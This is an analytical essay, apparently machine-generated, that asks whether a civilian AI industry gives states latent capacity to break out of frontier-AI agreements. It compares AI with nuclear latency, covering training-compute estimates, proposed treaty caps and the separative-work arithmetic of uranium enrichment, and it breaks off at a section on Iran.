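# Whether a civilian AI industry makes strategic AI latency unavoidable

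## Latent capability in nuclear technology and in AI

A country has latency if it lacks a capability but could acquire it within a given time, whether or not it intends to. The term comes from the study of nuclear weapons, where it describes countries that have no bomb but have the materials, plants and engineers to build one fairly soon. Writers on AI policy have borrowed it for countries that have no leading AI laboratory but could produce a strong AI system at short notice.

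A commercial AI industry employs the kind of people and owns the kind of machines needed to build a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached anywhere at the time. Any country with a thriving AI industry may therefore have latency automatically and be unable to get rid of it. If so, an international agreement that forbids the most advanced AI work and permits the rest would leave each of those countries a short step from breaking it.

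### Sagan's question

In a 2010 book chapter, *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, the political scientist Scott Sagan framed latency as the time a government would need to build a nuclear weapon if it chose to, starting from the expertise and technology it already has. Latency therefore comes in degrees. A country with a working enrichment plant, which concentrates the fissile part of uranium, may be months from a weapon, while a country with a research reactor and a good physics department may be many years away. Both have latency in a loose sense, but that description isn't very informative without an estimate of how long each would take.

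Sagan wanted the number for practical reasons. He wanted to know how fast Iran could turn its low-enriched uranium into a weapon, and whether new civilian nuclear programmes would make later military ones easier. He also asked what would be gained by lengthening the ninety days' notice a state must give before leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement under which most states renounce nuclear weapons. Finally, he asked how the stability of a world without nuclear weapons would depend on whether disarmed states needed five days or five years to rearm.

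Those last two puzzles are about timing between parties to an agreement. Breakout is a decision to use latent capability, openly or secretly, against an agreement. Breakout time runs from that decision to the moment the state has the forbidden capability. The response window is the time other states have to detect the breakout and act before it succeeds. If breakout takes twelve months, other states have at most twelve months to respond, and if they take nine to detect it, they have three left to act. Ninety days' notice of withdrawal is a useful warning if the departing state still needs two years, but a state that needs only six weeks can finish before its withdrawal takes effect.

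Sagan also complained that political scientists who tried to answer his question often ignored the technical facts that determine how fast a state can get the bomb, while technical writers often ignored the politics that determine whether a government can complete such a project. Anyone who estimates a country's breakout time just by counting its AI chips risks the same kind of mistake.

### Latency and hedging

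Japan is the standard example of a latent nuclear state. It built a large civilian nuclear industry and accumulated a large stock of separated plutonium (extracted from spent reactor fuel and usable in weapons), and it has the industrial capacity to make weapons from it. It has no nuclear weapons and belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Hedging means keeping or building latency on purpose, as insurance, and it was probably one of Japan's motives for building its nuclear fuel plants. Japan also had an ordinary energy motive, because it imports nearly all its fuel and long planned to recycle plutonium in its reactors. But an internal Foreign Ministry planning paper of 1969, which became public in the 1990s, recommended keeping the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons, whether or not Japan joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two motives were probably held in different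 offices, and an inspector could not have told them apart from the equipment, which would have been the same for either purpose.

Ariel Levite, a former deputy head of Israel's atomic energy commission, defined hedging in a 2002 article as a national strategy of maintaining, or at least appearing to maintain, a viable option to acquire nuclear weapons fairly quickly. A state can therefore hedge partly by bluffing, and a state with no such strategy can look as if it has one. Levite (2019), in *Nuclear Hedging and Latency*, took up the second problem, asking why so few of the states that analysts had believed to be seeking nuclear weapons ever acquired them. Part of his answer is that the estimates were too alarmist, because analysts inferred an intention to build the bomb from nuclear activity without seriously considering other motives, most of which fell far short of that.

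Observers can at least try to measure latency, which is what a state could do, but the state's equipment is poor evidence of hedging, which concerns why it has that capability. The distinction will matter for AI because the argument that latency is unavoidable does not depend on hedging. A government that had never considered breakout would still have latency as a side effect of its economy.

Levite took some comfort in how slowly nuclear programmes mature, because this gives outsiders time to work out what drives a programme and to influence its outcome. Whether an AI programme would give outsiders as much time depends on how developers make AI systems and what they need at each stage.

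### Making and running a frontier model

The models at issue are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure that uses arithmetic on these numbers to turn an input into an output. The parameters start out random, and training is the computation that makes them useful.

The first large run is pretraining. A computer feeds the network text, split into word fragments called tokens, and the network calculates a probability for each possible next token. The computer compares this with the token that actually came next, works out how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, and doing that well requires a lot of knowledge about the world.

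The size of such a run is easy to estimate. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip, and each token costs about six of them per parameter: two to calculate the prediction and four to work out the corrections. Total FLOP is therefore roughly

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Leading companies now publish few of these figures, but Meta published them for the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024. It had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Frontier training runs have since used far more.

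The time this arithmetic takes depends on the chips. Nvidia's H100, the usual standard for comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Meta used up to about 16,000 H100s. At full speed, they would have finished the run in four weeks, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. At 40% of full speed, the run takes about ten weeks.

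Because data centres contain many kinds of chip, analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same processing power. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, at the same 40% utilisation, would finish Meta's training run in eleven days. The unit is crude. Nvidia's H200 counts as one H100-equivalent because it does arithmetic at the same speed, but its larger, faster memory makes it noticeably better at running finished models.

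A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably follow instructions or complete long tasks. Developers teach it to do both in post-training, using examples of good answers and people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds more likely. Post-training once used a small share of the total computation, but leading developers now devote a lot of computation to it.

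A latecomer can skip part of this work in two ways. It can start with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, and so avoid the expense of pretraining. It can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch.

Inference is running the finished model to answer requests or do work. It is most of what customers pay an AI company for. The requirements differ from stage to stage:

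| Stage | Chips | Staff | Data | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Thousands to hundreds of thousands, with very fast links between them, for weeks or months | Researchers with experience of very large runs; engineers who keep the cluster working | Trillions of tokens of text and code, after heavy cleaning | Basic designs are public; the know-how for large, stable, efficient runs is mostly private |
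| Post-training | Often as many, but with looser links, since much of the work is generating attempts | Researchers; subject experts who write tasks and judge answers | Worked examples, ratings, tasks with checkable answers, sometimes a stronger model's outputs | Partly public; companies guard the details |
| Inference | Anything from one server to many large data centres | Operations and software engineers | Users' requests and documents | Good serving software is free to download |

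The same chip can do all three jobs, which is a large part of why people suspect that a civilian industry brings latency with it.

Inference also contributes to AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. To the extent that he is right, a data centre that only runs models can also be used for AI research, which makes it harder to distinguish using AI from developing it.

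### AI latency as a policy for Europe

The nuclear idea of latent capability entered AI policy as a recommendation. In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, published in May, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) argued that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier but also cannot safely depend entirely on those who do. They cite an estimate that a fully European set of digital technology would cost $300 billion and take ten years. Economists such as Luis Garicano, they note, would have Europe concentrate on adopting AI wherever it comes from. They find this economically sensible but object that it leaves no fallback if access to foreign models suddenly ends.

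One proposal is "AI latency", the capacity to produce a "good enough" system quickly in a crisis. It is modelled on Japan's nuclear latency and has five elements.

1. A flagship programme, in a permanent institution, to distil and adapt leading open-weight models. They point to Singapore's SEA-LION, which builds on models such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen.
2. Investment in strategic datasets and shared computing, enough to run serious pretraining on home soil.
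3. Domestic talent for every step from data engineering to deployment and safety.
4. Governments that buy some open-source AI and practise switching from one provider to another.
5. Agreement in advance on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, so that a known trigger starts the ramp-up. They want an equivalent of NATO's Article 5, the alliance's collective defence clause.

In nuclear terms, this is open hedging. Ward-Jackson and McBride are planning for a loss of supply, and nothing in their proposal involves cheating on a treaty. But a state that had signed an agreement to restrict frontier AI and worried about its neighbours would see in the same list more or less what it feared: a standing team that knows how to build models, computing capacity sized for pretraining, and a plan to build a full-scale general-purpose model on a known trigger. It could not easily object,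 because the proposal's selling point is that the investments are useful in peacetime, when the engineers who would build the emergency model do commercial work.

The neighbour should worry less than the list suggests if "good enough" means well below the frontier, since an agreement that restricts only the frontier might permit the emergency model. The proposal does not settle the matter, because it contains a promise of speed but no breakout time, which leaves Sagan's question unanswered. It also groups together two tasks of very different length. A competent team can deploy an existing open-weight model in days, while training a new one from scratch takes months even after the chips are in place.

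### International limits in late 2026

The worry about neighbours is still hypothetical, but less remote than it was a year ago. On 12 September the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Amodei's essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among democracies, then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought the most feasible international deal was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, that joint testing of models before release would be harder, and that a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). By November he was suggesting a law barring a much more capable model from helping to develop its successors for an initial 60 to 90 days.

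Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still regards an outright pause as infeasible and undesirable. The forecaster Eli Lifland disagrees. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international deal is probably necessary. The two disagree largely about how much time safety research needs. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If Lifland is closer to the truth, latency becomes a much bigger problem, because a limit would have to hold for many years despite whatever the civilian industry builds in that time.

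As of early December 2026, no published agreement between states caps the capability of AI models or the computation that goes into them. At a Washington summit in September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents, though Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. His account, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no limit on development. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) suggests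 a broader understanding, which other coverage of the meeting does not confirm. The firmest constraint on China's frontier work is a set of unilateral US restrictions on its access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reported that Washington tightened them that same week, including for chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Britain wants its G20 presidency in 2027 to produce a "Manchester Compact". The four guardrails in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) cover human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and keeping AI beneficial and away from bad actors, but they do not cap what anyone may build. Agreements that would set such a cap while leaving ordinary AI work alone exist only as drafts.

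## The argument that latency cannot be avoided

Those drafts assume that a country can give up frontier work and keep the rest of its AI economy. The argument that such a country would also keep its latency has no standard form, but it runs roughly as follows.

1. A thriving civilian AI economy puts skilled staff, compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to run them) and models within the state's reach.
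2. A frontier programme needs these same inputs.
3. A state that holds them can reach the frontier soon enough to matter.
4. No rule that leaves the civilian economy thriving can remove the inputs or make that time safely long.

Therefore every state with a thriving civilian AI economy has latency that it cannot eliminate, even under an agreement that limits what it does.

Premises 1 and 2 establish only that the state has useful resources within reach. A country with steelworks and shipyards may still need fifteen years to build an aircraft carrier. The argument depends mostly on the claims about speed and rules in premises 3 and 4.

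Premise 2 also needs qualifying, because inputs of the same kind can differ in quality. The premise is easiest to defend for hardware. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that one training cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects that the resources used to train a powerful model could later run millions of copies of it. But a state that wants to break out has to switch hardware from inference to training, which is harder because chips installed for inference may lack the fast links that pretraining needs.

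The gap is wider for staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can push the frontier and that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and it lists both among the facts that would help governments enforce a halt. During a halt, companies could still serve their existing models, so a country might employ thousands of AI engineers and have almost nobody who has designed a frontier training run. But the paper also predicts that AI will automate much of this research, in which case a state could replace some of the missing experts with copies of a model.

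Some people who study nuclear latency would object that the argument leaves out intention. Michael Malyshev, in The Strategist's *Nuclear latency and the future strategic environment* (2015), wanted a definition that covers both capability and intent. Including intent makes sense for an analyst who has to guess which country will build a bomb, but it helps less with a treaty meant to last for decades, because the other parties must also plan for future governments.

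### Strategic latency at Livermore

The phrase "strategic latency" comes from researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, who use it more broadly. Davis (2011), in *Strategic Latency and World Order*, defined it as a condition in which technologies that could give a military or economic advantage remain untapped. He was puzzled that so much remained untapped. By his count, only nine countries had acquired nuclear arsenals, while scores of others ran reactors that would give them a head start. Latency in chemical and biological weapons was even more widespread because the technology has civilian uses everywhere, yet few states had made such weapons. Davis concluded that access to technology had not been the main limit.

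He was less relaxed about the future. He observed that new technologies come more often from private companies than from secret government projects, so governments have to catch up with what their own industries can do. This is an early version of premise 1.

Later Livermore work broadened the term. In *Strategic Latency*, Davis and Nacht (2018) applied it to most technologies' capacity for both good and harm. They thought its essence was captured by a chapter on Chinese neuroscience, which describes civilian research as groundwork that a state could use for military purposes. Blanken and Davis, in *Technology Innovation Is Great, But Strategy Is Better*, use the term for the potential of emerging commercial technologies to shape or disrupt international security.

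These definitions include no length of time, and they attach latency to a technology, whereas Sagan attached it to a state. In the Livermore sense, it is nearly trivial that a civilian AI industry brings strategic latency, since almost any important technology does. Contributors to the 2018 book still disagreed about whether AI could have strategic effects at all. One of them, Joseph Pilat, who wrote before capable language models existed, judged that AI fell short of the standard set by nuclear weapons.

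Davis's observation about restraint is more useful here, but it offers limited reassurance because most of his latent states had never built the weapon. The leading AI states are already building frontier models and selling access to them, so an agreement would have to begin by stopping work already under way.

### A weak claim and a strong one

In 1976, the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether India, which had tested a nuclear device, "had" the bomb. He returned to the question in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), arguing that the useful answer is a schedule of how many weapons a government could mobilise and by when. He compared the bomb to the Swiss army, which does not really exist but could exist tomorrow if Switzerland decided today.

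The claim that AI latency is unavoidable needs the same treatment. Let K be a set of rules that leaves the civilian AI economy thriving. K might include limits on training runs, chips or research, along with inspections. Let L(K) be the shortest breakout time of a state that has fully obeyed K until the day it decides to break out. L(K) measures residual latency, the latency left to a state that complies and keeps its civilian AI economy.

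L(K) should be compared with R(K), the time other states would need to detect the breakout and act effectively against it. The response window is not a useful comparison because it can never last longer than the breakout. Latency is irreducible if L(K) is shorter than R(K) under every such K.

Suppose that under some agreement breakout takes ten months, and that other states need four months to notice and eight more to act. They would be two months too late. If better inspections cut detection time to one month, they would have a month to spare, even though the cheating state is no slower. Rules can therefore help by slowing the breakout or by speeding up the response.

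The claim is interesting because it is restricted to rules that spare the economy. A government could eliminate most of its latency by closing its data centres and moving its engineers into other work. But few governments would accept the economic damage, because AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) stresses this difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

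Irreducibility is a strong claim. A much weaker claim is that L(K) is never infinite. Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, makes this weaker claim about nuclear weapons in *Nuclear "Latency" and its Discontents* (2024). He calls true irreversibility an illusion, arguing that some latency will exist for as long as people remember how to build the bomb. States built it from scratch once, and building it again would be far easier because everyone now knows that it works.

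The weak claim is surely right about nuclear weapons, and it is right about AI for the same reason, which is that a treaty cannot erase knowledge. Thousands of people know roughly how to train a large model. But the claim implies very little. If a compliant state needed eight years to reach the forbidden capability, its latency would be permanent and hardly anyone would worry about it.

Ford sees this, and says in the same speech that he does not want to "over-make the point". He cares about how close a state is to a weapon and which state it is. Few people worry about Germany's part in Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium, but a great many worry about Iran's nuclear programme.

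*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, calls civilian and military AI "completely inseparable" because the same models, training techniques and hardware serve both. It concludes that restricting military AI while permitting civilian AI is "structurally impossible". It considers civilian and military nuclear technology partly separable, because inspectors can monitor how far a country enriches its uranium.

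This reasoning has two gaps. The premise covers what the inputs are but not how long a state would need to put them to use, so it supports the weak claim at most. The paper also considers a line between military and civilian use, whereas the draft agreements limit the size of training runs. An army and a bank may well run the same model, and it would be hopeless to permit one copy and forbid the other. A cap on training runs doesn't require anyone to tell the copies apart, because it limits the model that both can get.

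The paper makes a better argument elsewhere. It grants that limits on compute might make verification partly possible, but predicts that these limits will weaken as developers learn to get the same capability from fewer chips. This is the right kind of claim, since it is about L(K) shrinking over time, but the paper does not estimate how short L(K) would become.

Those who say that latency is irreducible also carry the heavier burden of proof, because their claim covers every possible K and a single workable K would refute it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) offers a candidate. The agreement would allow continued use of current AI, ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, restrict some research, and require every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in monitored facilities.

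Meta's Llama 3.1 training run used about 38 times as much compute as that cap allows. A state secretly running sixteen H100s at 40% of full speed would need about five years to reach the cap, while the 16,000 chips that Meta used would reach it in less than two days. A state could hide more than one such cluster, but the comparison shows that the fastest route is probably through the large data centres that the agreement permits and monitors. The host government could expel the inspectors at any time.

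Nuclear planners faced this problem in 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan to put nuclear plants under an international authority, conceded that the authority's guards could not stop a country from seizing a plant on its territory. As Ford recounts, the planners relied instead on spreading the plants across countries, so that if one country seized its plants, others would have similar plants within their own borders. In the terms used here, they accepted a short L(K) and tried to ensure that every other country could respond just as fast.

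A defender of the strong claim could still reply that the economy does not thrive under a K like this. The reply has some merit, since Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets. But if every rule that lengthens breakout counts as ruining the economy simply because it lengthens breakout, the argument becomes true by definition and is of no use to governments. The standard for a thriving economy has to be fixed in advance. A reasonable standard is that companies can keep running, adapting and selling models up to the permitted level, even though they lose the profits they expected from better ones.

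### Which frontier?

Premise 3 is also incomplete until someone specifies the frontier that the state has to reach.

If a pause freezes the AI frontier, the civilian economy still keeps buying chips, so the time needed to reach that frontier tends to fall. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

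*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests that a raw lead of this kind understates the initial delay. In its model, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because most of the follower's progress had come from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of these left to adopt as the gap closes. Two years into a pause, with compute doubling every six months, the same follower needs less than six months. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, not from data on any actual country. Still, the delay would plausibly shrink during any pause that lets the stock of chips grow, so a K that is safe in its first year may not be safe in its third.

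The frontier may instead keep moving, because a leading developer stays outside the agreement or because the agreement only slows development. Catching up is then far more expensive. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that a group of middle powers would need roughly $500 billion over four years to build a true frontier model. He is sceptical of the cheaper idea of a "fast follower" that stays about four months behind. If such a laboratory does all its own work, it spends nearly as much as the leader to produce something worse. If it copies the leader, it depends on access to the leader's models, which it may lose. And if a lead of a few months is decisive, even a reliable follower never has the capability that matters. If the frontier keeps moving, premise 3 is believable only for states that are already close to it.

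The last possible target is the "good enough" model that Ward-Jackson and McBride proposed. For this target L(K) is tiny, at least where an existing open-weight model will do, because no one can recall files that people all over the world have downloaded. The strong claim is nearly true here, but this is fairly harmless if the agreement permits such models.

An argument goes wrong when its evidence and its conclusion are about different targets. It is easy to show that many countries could have a decent model running within weeks, but that is not evidence that they could have a frontier model within weeks, which would be alarming.

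### Four kinds of AI economy

"A thriving civilian AI economy" is equally loose. It covers countries with very different things inside their borders, and the argument fails at a different point for each.

An adopter buys access to foreign models. Estonia, for example, arranged with OpenAI in 2025 to bring ChatGPT into its upper secondary schools. Such a country can make excellent use of AI without satisfying premise 1. When a foreign company runs the model in a foreign data centre, the customer receives answers, but the customer's government acquires neither the weights nor the chips. Local staff learn to use models, which is a different skill from making them. Ward-Jackson and McBride are troubled by the lack of a fallback, but it reassures a treaty partner worried about breakout.

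An adapter modifies open-weight models at home. In Singapore, the state-backed SEA-LION team further pretrains existing models on new text, then fine-tunes them on a smaller set of chosen examples. Singapore therefore has working models and people who know how to change them, so premise 1 holds to a fair extent. Premise 3 is the weakest step. To reach the frontier, the team would need far more compute and people who have managed very large training runs, and it has never tried to compete with American or Chinese laboratories.

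*The Tragedy of Productivity* cites the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in early 2025 as proof that a developer with limited resources can reach the frontier. But DeepSeek had already trained its own large models, and it worked in a country with several other strong laboratories, so its success is weak evidence that Singapore could do the same.

A host is a country with large data centres that foreign companies run. Leicht discusses two, the United Arab Emirates and Norway. He explains that leading laboratories are short of inference capacity and might build in any country that can offer a gigawatt of it within one to two years. The host's police could seize an enormous number of chips, but the engineers who operate them and the models that run on them are not the host's own. Premise 1 is therefore true of the chips but doubtful for the engineers and models. Seizing the data centres would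 also be about as conspicuous as a breakout can be, and would put future supplies at risk. The Emirates already had trouble persuading Washington to let the chips in.

Few countries fit one type exactly. The Emirates also train their own models, the Falcon series, so they are better placed than a pure host. Norway is closer to a pure host. Hosts still matter to treaty designers. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers it likely that every state able to host frontier development would eventually sign.

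A builder has its own frontier-scale laboratories and training clusters. The United States and China are the clear cases, and for them the first three premises need little defence. If a pause stopped frontier development, the leading American companies would already have the most advanced models, so breakout would mean training the next one with the same staff and in the same buildings. Premise 4 needs more defence. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their rules would be technically sufficient if governments put them into effect at once. They warned that advances in AI could make the rules less effective, and AI has advanced a great deal in the year since.

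## Whether civilian nuclear power is really different

The argument is appealing partly because *The Tragedy of Productivity* contrasts AI, whose civilian and military uses can't be separated, with nuclear technology, whose uses partly can. This contrast holds for some countries with nuclear power but not others, depending mostly on whether they enrich their own uranium.

### Electricity without the sensitive step

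Natural uranium is about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, gives 3–5% as typical for power reactors, 20% as the lowest level generally thought practicable in a weapon, and over 90% as usual for weapon-grade uranium. The other route to a bomb is plutonium, which forms in a running reactor. Reprocessing extracts it from the spent fuel. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes producing the highly enriched uranium or plutonium as the most difficult step in building a weapon.

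A country can have nuclear electricity without taking either step, by buying fuel, burning it for a few years and storing the spent rods. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 that made fuel rods for light-water reactors, the most common kind. Only a few countries have pursued reprocessing, according to a Carnegie Endowment study of nuclear recycling.

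A country that imports its fuel still has some latency. Its spent fuel contains plutonium, and Henry Sokolski, a critic whom Miller quotes, calls light-water reactors "nuclear bomb starter kits". But the country would have to build a reprocessing or enrichment plant before it could make a weapon from its fuel, and its supplier would probably stop deliveries as soon as anyone noticed. Ten more reactors of the same type would produce a lot more electricity but hardly shorten the time the country needs to make a weapon.

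### How much of the work is done at 4%

A country that enriches uranium for its own reactors is in a very different position. It usually uses gas centrifuges, which are fast-spinning cylinders filled with a gaseous uranium compound. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, leaving the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. A single centrifuge does very little enrichment, so operators link hundreds or thousands of them into cascades. Centrifuges that enrich uranium to 4% uranium-235 can also enrich it to 90% if the operators reconnect the cascades or pass the material through several times.

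Engineers measure the effort in units of separative work. Suppose a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and W kilograms of waste, known as tails, and that the fractions of uranium-235 in them are f, p and w. The work required is

P × V(p) + W × V(w) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (1 − 2x) ln((1 − x)/x).

V is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture becomes purer in either direction. The measure is convenient because a centrifuge does roughly the same number of separative work units a year, whatever the enrichment of the gas inside it.

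To make 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90% from natural uranium, with tails of 0.3%, a plant needs 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails, because all the uranium-235 has to end up in either the product or the tails. V is about 1.76 for the product, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for the feed. Using the unrounded values, the total is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 units.

Suppose the plant already holds a stock of 4% uranium for reactors, each kilogram of which took 5.28 units of work to make. A second stage can turn 27.1 kg of it into 1 kg of 90% uranium if it leaves its waste at the natural concentration, so the plant can reuse it as feed. Making those 27.1 kg took about 143 units, nearly three-quarters of the total. If the second stage strips its waste down to 0.3%, it needs less 4% uranium, and the work already done falls to about 128 units, or two-thirds of the total.

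The same calculation, with waste at the natural concentration, works for other starting points:

| Starting material | Amount needed for 1 kg at 90% | Units already done | Units left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 0 | 193 |
| 4% | 27.1 kg | 143 | 50 |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 177 | 16 |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 189 | 4 |

Much of the work of enriching uranium comes early because enrichment mostly means removing uranium-238, and most of that is gone by the time the uranium reaches 4% uranium-235.

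Civilian enrichment plants are also very large by military standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats 25 kg of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. That is the amount in just under 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%, which takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work to produce from natural uranium, or 1,400 from uranium already enriched to 4%. A large power reactor uses roughly 20 tonnes of fuel a year, and enriching that fuel takes over 100,000 units. A plant sized to supply one reactor could therefore make material for about twenty bombs a year from natural uranium, and for many more if it started with its stock of enriched fuel.

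Commercial enrichment plants supply dozens of reactors. Goldston, Walker and Glaser calculated in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* that an eighth of a plant with a capacity of 4 million separative work units a year could be reconfigured to produce enough material for 17 bombs a month. Inspectors would probably notice, but other governments would have very little time to respond. Carlson, in *"Peaceful" Nuclear Programs and the Problem of Nuclear Latency*, calls this danger "safeguarded proliferation", in which a state enriches uranium openly and under inspection until it decides to use the plant for weapons.

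Civilian enrichment therefore creates latency in the same way that, according to the argument, civilian AI does. Nuclear power looks separable from latency because most countries that use it don't enrich their own uranium.

### How often latency has led to weapons

In *Almost nuclear*, Fuhrmann and Tkach (2015) catalogued the 241 enrichment and reprocessing facilities they could identify from 1939 to 2012. They counted a country as latent if it had at least one in operation. This is a low threshold, since a laboratory that separates small amounts of plutonium meets it. Thirty-one countries qualified at some time, and ten of those later acquired nuclear weapons.

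Fuhrmann and Tkach code 22 of the 31 countries as having built at least some of their plants for military purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union enriched uranium because they wanted bombs, and built power stations later. The one-in-three rate is therefore not the chance that a civilian fuel industry leads to nuclear weapons.

Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 latent states. Ten obtained weapons, another seventeen had a weapons programme at some point, and only five (Belgium, Canada, the Czech Republic, the Netherlands and Spain) never had anything but energy programmes. In their statistical analysis, alliances, long-running rivalries and economic capacity account for which states acquire latency, while energy needs generally do not. Japan never obtained weapons and is not among the five, so it must be one of the seventeen. Miller lists Japan among the countries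 that never pursued weapons, so Whitlark and Mehta seem to define a weapons programme broadly.

Even so, if they are right about motives, most latent nuclear states deliberately sought latency, whereas an AI economy would bring it as a by-product. The nuclear record therefore probably overstates the risk from an ordinary country with a good AI industry. This difference is less reassuring about the United States and China, which are already competing at the frontier of AI.

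Miller asked the narrower question of whether power reactors make a country more likely to seek the bomb, or to get it. Twenty-eight countries had nuclear energy programmes between 1945 and 2009 without ever pursuing weapons. From 1954 to 2000, a country with a working power reactor had a 0.17% chance of starting a weapons programme in any given year, against 0.25% for a country without one. If reactors under construction are counted too, the chance is higher for countries with reactors, at 0.51% against 0.20%. But countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. Once Miller allowed for this, the apparent effect shrank to 40% higher odds, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven.

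Among countries that sought the bomb, four of the nine with energy programmes succeeded, as did three of the eight without. These samples are so small that counting North Korea as having an energy programme would change the success rates from 44% and 37.5% to 50% and 28.5%. Miller's data make a large effect unlikely, but they cannot exclude a modest one.

He gives a political explanation for the weak link between nuclear energy programmes and weapons programmes. An energy programme brings foreign contracts, inspectors and conspicuous buildings, so outsiders are more likely to detect a weapons programme alongside it. It also makes a country vulnerable to sanctions, because most reactors depend on foreign fuel and parts. Israel and North Korea secretly built reactors for plutonium without a civilian power industry to attract attention, and Iraq made great progress on enrichment in the 1980s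 largely unnoticed.

The second of these restraints works best on countries that import their fuel. A country that enriches its own uranium has less to fear from its suppliers, so dependence also gives countries one motive to enrich. Russia has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity, and RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that countries are considering their own enrichment as a hedge against supply shocks. Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europe to be able to build its own AI models for much the same reason.

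Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, casts doubt on the separation even for importers. He argues that nearly every state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help, and that outsiders would find a secret plant extremely hard to detect. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his description of a plant that could make enough material for one bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost as little as $20 million. Such a plant needs to do only about 5,400 units of work a year, roughly 1/750 of the capacity of Goldston and colleagues' commercial plant.

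If Kemp is right, a country can give up civilian enrichment and still have latency, although breaking out would take longer. This is again the weak claim that L(K) is never infinite. Yet most states that mastered the centrifuge did not go on to build weapons. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp attributed their restraint largely to valuable ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and partly to international norms. He also thought running a research programme was still hard. Libya, and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed because of their own institutions.

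### Iran's disputed line

Iran has both kinds of civilian nuclear industry. Its power station at Bushehr worries few governments, because it runs on Russian fuel and Russia has agreed to take the spent fuel back. Iran also enriches uranium, which it says is for peaceful purposes, and governments have argued over the enrichment for more than twenty years.

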